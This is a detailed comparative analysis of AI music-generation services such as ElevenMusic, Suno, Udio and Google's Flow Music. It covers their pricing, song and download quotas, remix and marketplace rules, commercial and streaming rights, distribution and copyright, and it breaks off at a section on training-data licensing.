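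The creator's share starts at 25% of the purchase price, according to ElevenLabs' *How do creators earn money on Music Marketplace?*, so a $20 sale would bring in $5 before fees and taxes. ElevenLabs promises active users a higher share over time. Sellers can upload at most five tracks a day and publish only one version of each, which should make it harder to fill the shop with near-copies. Buyers may not resell the music or put it on Spotify or other streaming services, according to ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*.

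A musician could sell well on ElevenLabs' marketplace without gaining any fans on ElevenMusic, or the reverse. Critics also questioned what the sellers are selling, as in The Decoder's article *Elevenlabs now lets you sell AI music you don't own*. ElevenLabs' terms let users, rather than the company, keep whatever rights they have in their songs, but a contract can't create a copyright where the law doesn't recognise one.

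ElevenLabs promotes both schemes by citing the $11 million it has paid out through its voice library. In the ElevenMusic launch post, the company calls the recipients only "creators", so readers could mistake the sum for musicians' income. ElevenLabs gave no equivalent figure for music.

Success with voices may not carry over to music, either. A customer can use the same narrator's voice for hundreds of scripts, and the narrator earns each time, but a customer who buys a song for an advertisement will probably want a different one next time. Millions of songs have already been made with the model, so there are many alternatives.

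### Remixing on Suno and Udio

Suno's rules are much clearer about credit and stricter about money. Suno's *Remix FAQ's* lists four remixing tools called Cover, Extend, Reuse and Speed. Creators can turn remixing on or off for each song at any time. Every remix, even a cover of a cover, links back to the original, and the original's creator can see a list of all its remixes.

Suno doesn't allow commercial use of remixes of other people's songs, because the remixer often can't know whether the original creator wrote the lyrics or generated them. Suno's *Can I monetize a Remix?* says people can make money from remixes of their own songs if they were paying subscribers when they made both versions. ElevenLabs is more generous to remixers because it lets them earn money, while Suno gives the original creator more control and a visible credit.

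Suno is also planning paid remixes of songs by established artists, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026). ElevenLabs' planned platform with Universal will likewise use only artists who opt in, but it will be separate from ElevenMusic.

Listening inside the service matters more on Udio because users can't download their songs and so have to find listeners there, whereas Suno subscribers can look elsewhere. People can play and remix tracks on Udio. In July the company added copy protection to its streams, citing the growth of its users' catalogue as one reason, Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reported. This type of software encrypts a stream so that only approved players can open it, which makes stream-ripping (saving audio from a site that doesn't offer downloads) harder.

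Established streaming services have started to offer remixing too, and they are more explicit about paying the original artist. Deezer's Remix Lab uses ordinary editing tools without AI, requires the artist's consent, and pays royalties on every stream of a remix, according to Constantin's *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (2026). Spotify is preparing an AI tool for covers and remixes, and independent musicians who use the distributors Believe and TuneCore can opt in and earn royalties, according to Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026).

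| Service | Artist's control over remixing | Artist's income from other people's remixes |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic | Can keep a song private | Launch post mentions no share |
| Suno, users' songs | Can switch remixing off for each song | None; no commercial use |
| Deezer Remix Lab | Must consent | Royalties on every stream |
| Spotify's planned AI tool | Must opt in | Royalties |

Spotify's tool could be the most serious competitor to ElevenMusic's remix button, since it would let people alter songs they already know. The tool may launch in the first quarter of 2027 at $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

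### Do people want to listen to AI music?

These listening features all need an audience, and the best public numbers on audience size come from Deezer, which uses software to detect AI songs. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on peak days. Those tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

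Comparing Deezer's upload and streaming figures makes the prospects for an AI streaming service look worse than they should. Deezer keeps the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people mostly have to search for them. The upload figure covers one day's new music, while the streaming figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of hits. New songs by unknown human musicians would also do badly by this measure. A fairer test would compare AI songs with human songs of the same age that Deezer hadn't recommended either.

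Poor sound quality is unlikely to be the main explanation. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97% of people couldn't tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one human-made song.

Many people already have AI songs in their collections without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The 57% includes people with only one such track, and the two groups aren't the same people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that listeners will accept an AI song mixed in with others when they don't know it's AI.

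ElevenMusic can't rely on that, because everyone who opens it knows the music is AI-generated. Among streaming users in the same survey, 61% would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points from a year earlier, and 41% would like to filter it out. Curiosity is enough to get people to install an app, but it is much weaker evidence that they will come back every day for the Late Night station.

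ElevenLabs expects its users to start by listening and then move on to remixing. Its relaunch post promised to turn "passive listeners into active participants". This is a reasonable reply to the Deezer numbers, which measure how often people play finished songs, not how much they enjoy changing them. Someone who turns a stranger's ballad into a drum and bass track for fun can be satisfied even if nobody else hears it. Suno's subscribers already pay mainly to make songs.

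But it weakens the promise to artists. Users make a million or more songs on ElevenMusic every month, and at three minutes each, one listener would need nearly six years to play them all without a break. Some of those songs stay private, but if most users would rather make their own music than hear other people's, the average published song will have hardly any audience. For 1,000 musicians to reach the reported earnings threshold, listeners would have to play their songs at least 11 million times.

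The app counts each remix against a free user's daily limit, so ElevenLabs limits the activity that is supposed to make its service different from Spotify. To tell whether listeners are becoming participants, we would need to know how many of them ever remix a song and how often anyone plays the results. The launch post gives neither number, and the figure of a million songs a month only measures how many are made.

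## Free limits and subscription prices

ElevenMusic's subscription costs the same in December 2026 as it did at launch, but it includes fewer songs. In April, the Pro plan cost almost exactly the same as Suno's. ElevenLabs has since reduced both the free and paid allowances, while Suno kept its prices and credits the same when it replaced its models.

### ElevenMusic in April and now

On 1 April, free users could generate seven songs a day, including remixes. Pro cost $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year. Music Business Worldwide reported that subscribers got up to 500 tracks a month, more than 500 GB of storage and a wider choice of styles and moods.

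The yearly plan worked out at $7.99 a month, 20% less than paying monthly, but it saved money only for subscribers who stayed at least ten months. The free limit of seven songs a day allowed 210 in a 30-day month, and Pro offered 2.4 times as many. A subscriber who used the whole Pro quota paid 2.0 cents a song, or 1.6 cents on the yearly plan.

The help page *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists lower limits of five tracks a day on the free plan and 400 a month on Pro. ElevenLabs has therefore cut the free allowance by 29% and the paid one by 20%. A Pro song now costs 2.5 cents on the monthly plan. On the yearly plan it costs 2.0 cents, the same as monthly subscribers paid in April.

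Storage limits also shrank: The AI Musicpreneur lists 5 GB for free users and 100 GB for Pro, a fifth of the launch figure. A three-minute song at CD quality takes up about 32 MB. If ElevenLabs stores songs at that quality, 5 GB holds roughly 157 of them, about what a free user can make in a month. A Pro subscriber who made as many songs as the plan allows would fill 100 GB in about eight months.

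The undated help page still lists a limit of ten WAV downloads a month for Pro subscribers, which ElevenLabs replaced in September, so the company probably cut the song quotas before then. The lower quotas seem to have stayed in place after September's changes, because the download allowances Mulliner announced that month use the same numbers, five a day and 400 a month. In late November White confirmed the free tier and the $9.99 price without mentioning quotas.

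Pro subscribers can request up to four versions of a song at once, but ElevenLabs doesn't explain on its help page whether that uses one of the 400 monthly tracks or four. The AI Musicpreneur describes the quota as 400 generations with up to four variations each. Read literally, that means as many as 1,600 recordings a month at 0.6 cents apiece. If each version counts separately, someone who always requests four can try only 100 prompts a month. The calculations below cautiously assume that each version counts separately.

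### Suno's credits

Suno's free users get 50 credits a day. Pro subscribers get 2,500 a month for $10, and Premier subscribers get 10,000 for $30. Annual billing lowers the prices to the equivalent of $8 and $24 a month. Suno's *Spring Sale* advertised the annual discount as a first-year offer, but *Start making music for free*, a later version of the same page, lists the same prices without the sale. Those prices were still in place on 5 November, two months after the v6 launch, according to Tools.us.org's *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

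Suno says Pro's credits cover up to 500 songs and Premier's up to 2,000, or five credits a song, the same as on the free plan. But these figures predate v6, and Blanco (2026) warned in October, in *¿Cuánto cuesta Suno en 2026?*, that the number of credits needed may vary with the model and the feature.

At five credits a song, Suno Pro costs 2.0 cents a song on monthly billing and 1.6 cents on yearly billing. ElevenMusic Pro cost the same in April, so ElevenLabs apparently based its launch offer on Suno's. Suno Premier costs 1.5 cents a song on monthly billing and 1.2 cents on yearly billing.

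Suno is also more lenient with subscribers who run out of credits. Once they have used their monthly credits, they get up to 50 more a day, according to its help page. A Pro subscriber who makes 25 songs a day would run out after 20 days and could then make ten a day, for a total of 600 songs in a 30-day month.

Suno subscribers can also buy extra credits. In an older App Store listing, 500 credits cost $4 and 4,000 cost $30, or 3.75 to 4 cents a song, about twice the Pro rate. At those prices, a Pro subscriber who wants 1,000 songs in a month would pay a total of $30, the same price as Premier, which includes 2,000 songs. Purchased credits don't expire, but they can only be used with an active subscription. Monthly and daily credits don't carry over.

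In November Suno added a fourth plan, Platinum, at $120 a month or $100 a month on yearly billing. It is mainly for people who want videos, and includes 20,000 credits for Visuals, Suno's new video generator, along with 15,000 song credits, enough for 3,000 songs. *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips* (Hans, 2026) lists the same number of video credits at $99.99 when bought alone, so the songs cost about $20 extra on monthly billing and almost nothing on yearly billing. For someone who only wants songs, Platinum is the worst value of Suno's plans, at 4 cents a song on monthly billing.

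Suno sells the two kinds of credit separately, so they aren't interchangeable (Brody, 2026, *Introducing Visuals*). A musician with no interest in video would do better with Premier. Even someone who wants videos may find 20,000 credits modest. A ten-second clip in standard quality uses 300, so the allowance covers about three videos for three-minute songs if every clip comes out right the first time.

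### Udio's shorter songs

Udio's plans cost nearly the same as Suno's and include more songs, but the songs are shorter. Standard costs $10 a month, or $8 a month if billed yearly, and includes 2,400 credits. Pro costs $30 a month, or $24 if billed yearly, and includes 6,000 credits. Toolradar confirmed these prices on Udio's site on 25 November.

Standard is enough for 1,200 songs of 130 seconds a month at two credits each. That works out to 0.8 cents a song, a third of ElevenMusic's current price. Most people want a longer song and have to extend it. The first request uses four credits, and the user could then get to three minutes with one long extension or two short ones. If extensions use as many credits as new songs, either route adds four more. Standard would then give about 300 three-minute songs a month at 3.3 cents each, with a choice of two takes at every step.

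Generating two complete three-minute songs to choose between costs 4 cents on Suno Pro and 5 cents on ElevenMusic Pro. Udio is still cheapest on this measure, but by a much smaller margin than on price per credit.

Udio charges 20% more per credit on Pro, its larger plan, than on Standard. When the company first sold subscriptions, Standard came with 1,200 credits and Pro with 4,800, as The Decoder's *AI music app Udio rolls out new features and subscription plan* reported. The prices were the same as today's, so credits were 25% cheaper on Pro. Udio has since doubled Standard's allowance but raised Pro's by only a quarter.

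Udio's free plan is the most restrictive of the three. Users get 100 credits a month and can spend at most ten a day, so using all ten every day exhausts them in ten days. CostBench's *Udio Free Plan 2026* also lists a limit of three 130-second songs a day, while 32-second songs are limited only by credits. A month's credits cover at most 50 of the 130-second songs.

According to *Udio pricing 2026* (Adi, 2026), Udio also sells credits without a subscription, at $3 for 100 or $25 for 1,000, and these never expire. A long song made this way costs 5 or 6 cents, about six or seven times the Standard rate. Still, someone who needs fewer than about 150 songs would pay less than the price of one month's subscription.

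### The three services and Google's Flow Music

Google's Flow Music is a useful check on the going price because Google doesn't need to match a start-up's subscription plan. The service, formerly called Producer.ai and before that Riffusion, runs on Google's Lyria 3 Pro music model. Users get credits, as on Suno. Tools.us.org's *Producer.ai Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* lists three paid plans at $6, $18 and $48 a month, billed yearly.

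Google equates the $6 plan's 3,000 credits with roughly 600 songs, according to rgb.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion*, or about 1 cent per song. A request uses about five credits and returns up to two clips, according to useapi.net's *FlowMusic API v1* (2026), so Google seems to count each pair as one song, and the real price per song may be lower.

The table assumes 30-day months and subscribers who use their whole allowance. Prices in brackets are for yearly billing.

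| Plan | Price a month | Allowance | Songs a month | Cost per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic free, April | $0 | 7 songs a day | 210 | None |
| ElevenMusic free, now | $0 | 5 songs a day | 150 | None |
| ElevenMusic Pro, April | $9.99 ($7.99) | 500 songs | 500 | 2.0¢ (1.6¢) |
| ElevenMusic Pro, now | $9.99 ($7.99) | 400 songs | 400 | 2.5¢ (2.0¢) |
| Suno free | $0 | 50 credits a day | 300 | None |
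| Suno Pro | $10 ($8) | 2,500 credits | 500 | 2.0¢ (1.6¢) |
| Suno Premier | $30 ($24) | 10,000 credits | 2,000 | 1.5¢ (1.2¢) |
| Suno Platinum | $120 ($100) | 15,000 credits, plus video | 3,000 | 4.0¢ (3.3¢) |
| Udio free | $0 | 100 credits, 10 a day | 50 of 130 seconds | None |
| Udio Standard | $10 ($8) | 2,400 credits | 1,200 of 130 seconds | 0.8¢ (0.7¢) |
| Udio Pro | $30 ($24) | 6,000 credits | 3,000 of 130 seconds | 1.0¢ (0.8¢) |
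| Flow Music Starter | ($6) | 3,000 credits | 600 | (1.0¢) |
| Flow Music Plus | ($18) | 10,000 credits | 2,000 | (0.9¢) |
| Flow Music Member | ($48) | 30,000 credits | 6,000 | (0.8¢) |

ElevenMusic, Suno and Udio all charge about $96 a year for their cheapest plan. Google charges a quarter less and gives more full-length songs. Compared with Google's, ElevenMusic's price now looks expensive, whereas in April it was ordinary, but a difference of a cent or two per song will matter to very few people. The services differ far more in the terms attached to the songs. Udio doesn't allow downloads, and Suno Pro includes only 20 a month.

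### A casual user, a daily user and a perfectionist

Someone who wants a birthday song a few times a year doesn't need to pay for any of these services. Each day, ElevenMusic allows five free attempts, Suno allows ten songs from five prompts, and Udio provides ten credits, enough for two long requests and one short one. A user who doesn't like any of the songs can try again the next day.

Subscribing would be poor value for this person. If they make 20 songs in a month, ElevenMusic Pro costs them 50 cents a song, 20 times the price in the table. Udio's $3 credit pack suits them better, and ElevenLabs' help page lists no similar pack.

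A casual user who compares the free versions is comparing ElevenLabs' newest model, which Mulliner's announcement doesn't restrict to Pro, with Suno's lightest one.

The free limits matter more for a daily user. Five songs a day is still generous for a hobby, and a person who makes that many on ElevenMusic never has to pay. On Udio, five long songs use up the day's credits, and at that rate the month's credits are gone by the tenth day.

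Suno's free plan allows ten songs a day, which would require a paid plan on ElevenMusic. That is up to 300 songs a month, three-quarters of what ElevenMusic Pro provides for $9.99. The free allowance also makes Suno Pro look weak for customers who only want more songs, since it adds only 200 a month to the free maximum, at 5 cents each. ElevenMusic Pro adds 250 at 4 cents each, and Udio Standard adds 1,150 shorter songs at less than a cent each.

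Suno evidently expects people to pay for other things, such as better models, the right to sell their songs and more advanced editing tools. Adi makes this argument about Udio, where free users don't get Voice Control or Style Blending, and advises people to choose a plan by those features before they count credits. The advice fits Suno much better than Udio, whose free allowance is so small that a regular user would have to pay anyway. ElevenLabs is in between. Its Pro plan adds stem separation, style packs, cover art and statistics about each song, but the plan's description lists the larger quota first.

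Some Suno users resent paying for these extras. Tools.us.org counted complaints in 100 App Store reviews from late October and early November. The most common complaint, about the subscription's cost and the features reserved for subscribers, appeared in only eight reviews. Tools.us.org identified complaints by keyword rather than by having someone read and judge each review.

The third kind of user throws most songs away. A musician who keeps one song in 20 would get about seven songs worth keeping a month from ElevenMusic's free plan, 15 from Suno's and two or three from Udio's. Among the paid plans, ElevenMusic Pro would provide 20 a month at 50 cents each, Suno Pro 25 at 40 cents, Suno Premier 100 at 30 cents, and Udio Standard 60 shorter songs at 17 cents.

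Discarded songs count toward the quota. eesel AI's *Suno review (2026)* calls this the loudest recurring complaint on Suno's Reddit forum and therefore treats Pro's 500 songs as a soft ceiling. The number of good songs a plan yields depends mostly on how often the model produces one, so a service that succeeds once in ten tries is better value than a somewhat cheaper one that succeeds once in 20.

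The best plan also depends on how the musician works. Suno makes songs in pairs, so 500 songs are only 250 requests. Someone who rewrites the prompt each time they dislike the result gets 250 tries on Suno Pro, 400 on ElevenMusic Pro if they ask for one version at a time, and 600 on Udio Standard. ElevenMusic thus allows more rewrites than Suno at the same price, but someone who reuses the same prompt until they get a song they like will prefer Suno's 500 songs.

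Suno's free plan gives users ten songs a day from five requests. In April, ElevenMusic's free plan allowed seven requests a day, which gave users fewer songs than Suno but more chances to improve a prompt. ElevenMusic has since cut its limit to five requests a day, the same as Suno's, but Suno returns twice as many songs.

Suno is the safer choice for anyone who might need more songs later. Suno subscribers can move up to Premier or buy credits, but ElevenLabs describes only two plans for its app, and its help page doesn't mention extra songs for sale. An ElevenMusic user who reaches 400 tracks would apparently have to wait until the next month to make more. Replacing only a bad section in Composer might make the quota last longer, but ElevenLabs doesn't say on its help page whether a replaced section counts as a whole track.

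### Daily caps and monthly pools

The free plans of ElevenMusic and Suno cap use each day, while the paid plans provide a monthly allowance. A daily cap is more restrictive for someone who makes many songs in one day than for someone who spreads the same number over a month.

A musician who makes 30 songs every Saturday would make 120 over four weeks, fewer than the 150 a daily user can make free on ElevenMusic each month. But ElevenMusic's free plan is capped at five songs a day, so the Saturday musician can make only 20 of those 150. On Suno, it would be 40 out of 300. To make all 120 songs, the musician has to pay for Pro, and then leaves 280 of its 400 tracks unused.

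Someone who writes a song or two after dinner would never notice the cap.

A daily cap interrupts people while they are working, often just as they have figured out what was wrong with the prompt. But it resets the next day, so a failed song doesn't reduce how many they can make later. A monthly pool lets people keep working on an idea, but every failed song in the first week leaves one fewer for the last. Careful subscribers will probably ration themselves and end the month with unused credits, which expire at Suno.

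The cap also helps the companies by keeping free users from taking a month's worth of computing in one evening and by giving people a reason to come back every day. Daily visits matter more to ElevenLabs than to a company that only sells a song generator, because ElevenMusic also needs people to listen to each other's songs.

Udio's free plan has both a daily and a monthly limit, so people can't save credits for a long session or keep up a daily habit past the tenth day. Suno's subscribers start with a pool of credits and get a daily allowance once it runs out. ElevenLabs' help page doesn't list a similar fallback. If there is none, a Pro subscriber who makes 400 tracks in the first two weeks can't make any more that month, while free users still get five a day.

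## Downloads and the right to use the songs

Subscription quotas limit how many songs a user can make. Users need separate permissions to download a song, earn money from it or release it on Spotify, and a plan may include only some of these.

### Four separate permissions

Suppose someone has made a jazz song with an AI music app and a café wants to use it in an advertisement. The maker needs permission to download the song and to use it commercially. Putting it on Spotify also requires the right to release it on streaming services, which AI companies often treat separately from other commercial uses.

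The permissions to make, download and publish a song affect different people. Making a song mainly uses the AI company's computing time. Once a user downloads the file, the company can no longer control where it goes. A song in a café's advertisement competes with background music the café would otherwise have licensed, and a song on Spotify competes with human musicians for royalties. Some of those musicians' labels and publishers license music to the AI companies, so they have good reason to want limits on streaming releases in particular.

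Some licenses allow a song to be used in other media but not released on its own. Buyers on ElevenLabs' Music Marketplace can license a song for an advertisement but can't put it on Spotify. According to *AI Tool Commercial Rights*, the distributor LabelGrid's guide for its customers, the song generators Mubert and Beatoven.ai license their music for use in videos, podcasts and apps, but don't allow its release as standalone tracks on any plan.

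### ElevenLabs' web tool

ElevenLabs has published detailed terms for its web tool since the tool's first month. In August 2025, free users could generate 11 minutes of music a month, but they couldn't download it or use it commercially (ElevenLabs, 2025). Paying subscribers could do both, although they couldn't use the songs in offline television, radio, films or advertisements, or at large public events.

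The first terms banned releasing songs on streaming services such as Spotify under the free plan and the Enterprise plan, which is for large companies, but not under the five plans in between. ElevenLabs didn't explain the difference in the terms. It may have worried about scale, because Enterprise customers negotiate their own limits and could release thousands of songs.

The rules became stricter for customers who joined on or after 21 November. Under ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025), only subscribers on the Creator plan or above could release songs on streaming services. Everyone below the Enterprise plan had to credit the company with words such as "Created in collaboration with ElevenLabs", at least as prominently as the surrounding text. Creator subscribers couldn't use their songs in podcasts, while Pro subscribers could if the podcast had no sponsor. These terms were still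 on ElevenLabs' website when the app launched in April 2026.

ElevenLabs had removed most of these distinctions by 9 October 2026. Every plan now includes commercial use online and offline, except in film, television, radio and larger video games. A game counts as small if it has earned less than $500,000 and its developer earned less than $1 million from all games in the last financial year. A developer whose game exceeds those limits has 60 days to get a plan that covers it.

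| Web tool's rule | August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads on the free plan | None | None | None |
| Commercial use on the free plan | None | None | Yes, with exceptions |
| Streaming release | Starter to Business | Creator to Business; Enterprise by agreement | Creator and above |
| Credit to ElevenLabs | No rule in the music terms | All plans below Enterprise | Free plan only |

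The free plan's commercial rights are of little use because free users still can't download their songs. White's November guide describes the commercial licence as part of the paid plans, so a free user should check with ElevenLabs before relying on the table in the terms.

The web tool's download limits are now mostly irrelevant to new songs. A Creator subscriber, for example, can download 250 minutes a month but generate only 62. Among the self-service plans with downloads, only Business has a download limit lower than its generation limit.

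### ElevenMusic before and after September

ElevenMusic has its own terms of use, so a Pro subscriber to the app can't assume they have the streaming rights that come with the web tool's Pro plan.

Downloads were a minor part of the app in its first months. In May, the AI Musicpreneur listed ten high-quality WAV (uncompressed audio) downloads a month for Pro subscribers, who could make 400 songs a month. On its help page, ElevenLabs doesn't mention compressed files such as MP3s, or any downloads for free users.

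In June, ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI* gave the app's main use as "Personal music creation and community" and directed people who needed music for commercial work to ElevenCreative. The company wasn't yet presenting the app as a place to make music for sale.

On 11 September, ElevenLabs gave free users five lossless downloads a day and raised Pro's allowance to 400 a month. Lossless files lose no quality to compression. Both allowances match the number of songs users can make, so users can save nearly all their songs. A free user can now save 150 lossless files in a 30-day month, 15 times what a Pro subscriber could save before.

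Mulliner wrote in the announcement that users on every plan, including the free one, have rights in their songs as soon as they create them, and that cancelling or downgrading doesn't change this. A musician could therefore subscribe for a month, make an album and cancel without losing the right to use it.

A footnote to the ElevenMusic announcement says that rights and commercial use vary by plan, and refers readers to the app's terms of use. Free users have some rights, but not necessarily the same ones as subscribers, so they should check those terms before selling a song or sending it to Spotify. They would also be wise to credit ElevenLabs, since the company requires this on the web tool's free plan.

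ElevenLabs blocks downloads of tracks that "reference other artists' songs". Mulliner doesn't define "reference", but the heading above the rule is about protecting the original creator, so the rule probably covers remixes of other people's tracks. If so, someone who turns a stranger's jazz song into a bossa nova can play the result in the app but can't download it.

Under that arrangement, people could take original songs out of ElevenMusic but could only play remixes there. This would protect musicians who let others remix their songs, because a remixer couldn't upload the new version to Spotify and compete with the original there.

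### Suno's monthly caps

Suno introduced download caps for paying subscribers eight days before ElevenLabs raised its limits. Those subscribers could previously download as many songs as they liked. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) set the limits at 20 a month on Pro and 60 on Premier, starting on 3 September.

Suno's free users get up to seven trial downloads in total, for personal use only. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits*, which cites Suno's help pages as of 14 October, adds that this allowance applies to accounts opened before 3 September. People who joined later get only occasional trial downloads. Mubert competes with Suno, but customers can check the rule themselves.

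Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains how the company counts:

- One song uses one download, whatever the file format.
- The song's separate parts, such as the vocals and drums, come with it at no extra cost.
- Downloading the same song again is free, and failed downloads don't count.
- Unused downloads expire each month on the billing date.

Subscribers who reach the cap can buy more downloads, though Suno doesn't give a price in the announcement or the FAQ. Premier subscribers also get unlimited downloads from Suno Studio, so the cap of 60 matters mainly to those who don't want to work in Studio.

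The limits also apply to songs from before September. Someone with 500 older songs would need 25 months to download them all on Pro, and couldn't download any new ones during that time. The songs stay in the user's library, where people can still play and share them.

Suno subscribers also have to use a download on a song before they get the commercial rights to release, sell or license it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. At ElevenLabs, a user's rights start when they make the song.

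Suno subscribers who cancel keep commercial rights to the songs they downloaded while paying. Songs they didn't download fall under the free plan's limits, and free downloads don't come with commercial rights, so subscribers have good reason to download their best songs before they leave. ElevenMusic subscribers have less reason to hurry, since the free plan still includes five downloads a day.

Suno's terms also forbid users to get around the caps by recording a song as it plays or using stream-ripping software, and Suno can close the accounts of those who do. The company hasn't explained how it would catch them, but it reserves the right to mark each song with the user's plan and whether the download was permitted. Users may not remove those marks to hide where a song came from. If Suno shared a way to read the marks, a distributor could spot a copy that someone had recorded instead of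 downloading.

### What a saved song costs

At yearly prices, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays 2 cents per download on ElevenMusic Pro and 40 cents on Suno Pro.

| Plan | Price a month, billed yearly | Downloads | Cost per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenMusic free | $0 | 5 a day | None |
| ElevenMusic Pro | $7.99 | 400 a month | 2¢ |
| Suno free, older accounts | $0 | 7 in total | None |
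| Suno Pro | $8 | 20 a month | 40¢ |
| Suno Premier | $24 | 60 a month, unlimited from Studio | 40¢ or less |
| Udio Standard | $8 | None | No downloads |

For most people, the difference between the two Pro plans is smaller than the twentyfold gap suggests, because few subscribers want to save 400 songs a month. Someone who saves 20 pays 40 cents a song on either service, and could save that many on ElevenMusic without subscribing.

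The cap of 20 downloads a month matters less to musicians who keep only a few of the songs they generate. A Suno Pro subscriber who keeps one song in 20 would have at most 25 to save each month. Saving all 25 would mean buying five more downloads or waiting until the next month. Twenty songs are enough for two ten-track albums. Someone who makes short pieces for daily videos would run out much sooner.

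Casual users have a clearer reason to prefer ElevenMusic. Someone who makes five birthday songs a year would use up Suno's seven trial downloads in the second year. On ElevenMusic, they could save every song as long as ElevenLabs keeps its current allowance.

### Why Suno introduced caps, and who objected

Suno agreed to the outline of its download caps in November 2025, when it settled a lawsuit with Warner. According to Warner's announcement, subscribers would have a monthly limit and could pay for more downloads, while free users couldn't download songs at all. Suno's seven trial downloads therefore give free users slightly more than the announced terms did.

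Suno justifies the limits by saying they "make it harder for bad actors to mass-export music". Music Business Worldwide took this as a reference to people who upload large numbers of Suno songs to streaming services, in some cases to collect royalties from artificial plays. An artists' rights coalition had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory" earlier in the year.

Deezer's figures on fraudulent plays of AI tracks suggest the concern is serious. In *'Great music is made by people'*, an August opinion piece for TechRadar, Graham Barlow welcomed Suno's limits and watermarking plans as an attempt to fix a problem that the company's own success had helped create.

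The labels presumably have a commercial motive too, since AI songs that stay inside Suno don't compete with the labels' artists for royalties on Spotify.

The caps don't stop a fraudster who pays for Premier, though, because Premier subscribers can download as much as they like through Studio. Subscribers on cheaper plans who follow the rules lose more, since on yearly billing they would have to pay three times as much for unlimited downloads. Watermarks and fingerprints, which help distributors recognise AI songs, seem better suited to preventing fraud because they can work however many files a person has.

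The newsletter writer Roo objected that most reports gave the new limits without explaining what subscribers had lost. Pro had never metered downloads before the September change, which also affected songs people had already made.

Annual subscribers have the strongest complaint, because some had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads. In its FAQ, Suno tells them only that they can cancel. The answer doesn't mention a refund or let them keep the old terms until their year ends.

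### Udio's closed platform

Udio restricts downloads more than Suno does. It disabled them entirely in October 2025, after settling with Universal, and became a closed platform. Even paying subscribers can't download a song to use in a video or send one to a distributor.

Udio probably still didn't allow downloads in December 2026. The copy protection that Advanced Television reported in July would make little sense if users could download the songs, although a service that sold some downloads might also want it. *Best AI Music Generators 2026* (Kowalski, 2026) also describes Udio's downloads as frozen, but it is weaker evidence because it first appeared in July and its November update may not have included a fresh check.

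In February, Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, contrasted the company's service with closed platforms, arguing for "open studios, not walled gardens". Suno is still more open than Udio, but ElevenMusic is now more open than Suno, at least for original songs.

### Getting a song onto Spotify

A musician who has a file and the right to release it usually still needs a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services. Distributors set their own rules and can refuse a song that the AI company's terms allow.

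In April 2026, Believe blocked distribution of music made with Suno, according to Axios. Believe owns TuneCore, which many independent musicians use to release their songs. It isn't clear whether the block extended to TuneCore, or to other song generators without training licences.

Suno and Believe announced a licensing deal on 8 September, a day before Suno launched its v6 models with Believe as a partner. Believe has little reason to refuse songs from models it helped develop. It could still treat songs from Suno's retired models differently, so a musician with an older Suno album should ask before paying for distribution. ElevenLabs' training licences probably give distributors less reason to refuse its songs.

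LabelGrid tells its customers to make sure they have a paid subscription to the AI tool and that the tool's licence specifically covers streaming services. A free ElevenMusic user would not meet the first requirement, even with a lossless file and permission from ElevenLabs.

Under ElevenLabs' October terms, anyone who releases a song is responsible for following the streaming service's rules on disclosing the use of AI. ElevenLabs may mark songs as AI-generated, but it doesn't promise that every file has a watermark. Its marks also don't replace the user's own disclosure.

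SoundCloud is a simpler route because people can upload their own music there without a distributor. ElevenMusic has a button that saves a finished track directly to SoundCloud, and White doesn't describe it as a Pro feature. But ElevenLabs' marketplace rules count SoundCloud as a streaming platform, so making a song public there may count as a release, which the user's plan might not allow.

### Whether anyone owns the copyright

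US copyright law requires a human author, so a song made entirely by AI doesn't qualify for protection. On a help page quoted in Dynamoi's *Can You Sell Suno Music?*, Suno tells subscribers that they "own the songs" but warns that the material "may not be eligible for copyright protection".

The two statements are compatible. Suno promises not to claim the song for itself, but it can't promise that the law will protect the song from other people. ElevenLabs makes the same limited promise. LabelGrid warns that with most AI tools the company keeps the copyright and the customer gets only a licence, which doesn't match what Suno and ElevenLabs tell their customers.

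People can still sell a song that has no copyright. The café can pay for the jazz song and use it in its advertisement. But if a rival café copies the recording, the first café and the song's maker may both lack a copyright claim to stop it. A business that needs a jingle nobody else can use should be wary of a fully AI-generated one, even if the licence allows commercial use.

A user who writes lyrics or adds a saxophone solo they recorded has a much stronger claim to copyright than someone who typed only "smooth jazz with powerful lyrics." The parts that the user created have a human author, so they can qualify for protection even if the generated music around them doesn't.

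The services' own terms fill only part of this gap. Suno can close the account of a user who rips a song from its site, but someone who copies the same song from Spotify may never have agreed to Suno's terms.

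## Where the training music came from

Most of the recordings that a music model learns from are under copyright, and each usually has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and tends to belong to the songwriter or a publisher. The other covers the recording and tends to belong to a record label. To license a single record for training, an AI company therefore needs permission from the owners of both, and if three people wrote the song, it may have to ask three publishers.

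Suno and Udio trained their first models on music without asking permission. Since August 2025, ElevenLabs has pitched its music model to musicians as fully licensed.

### ElevenLabs' first partners

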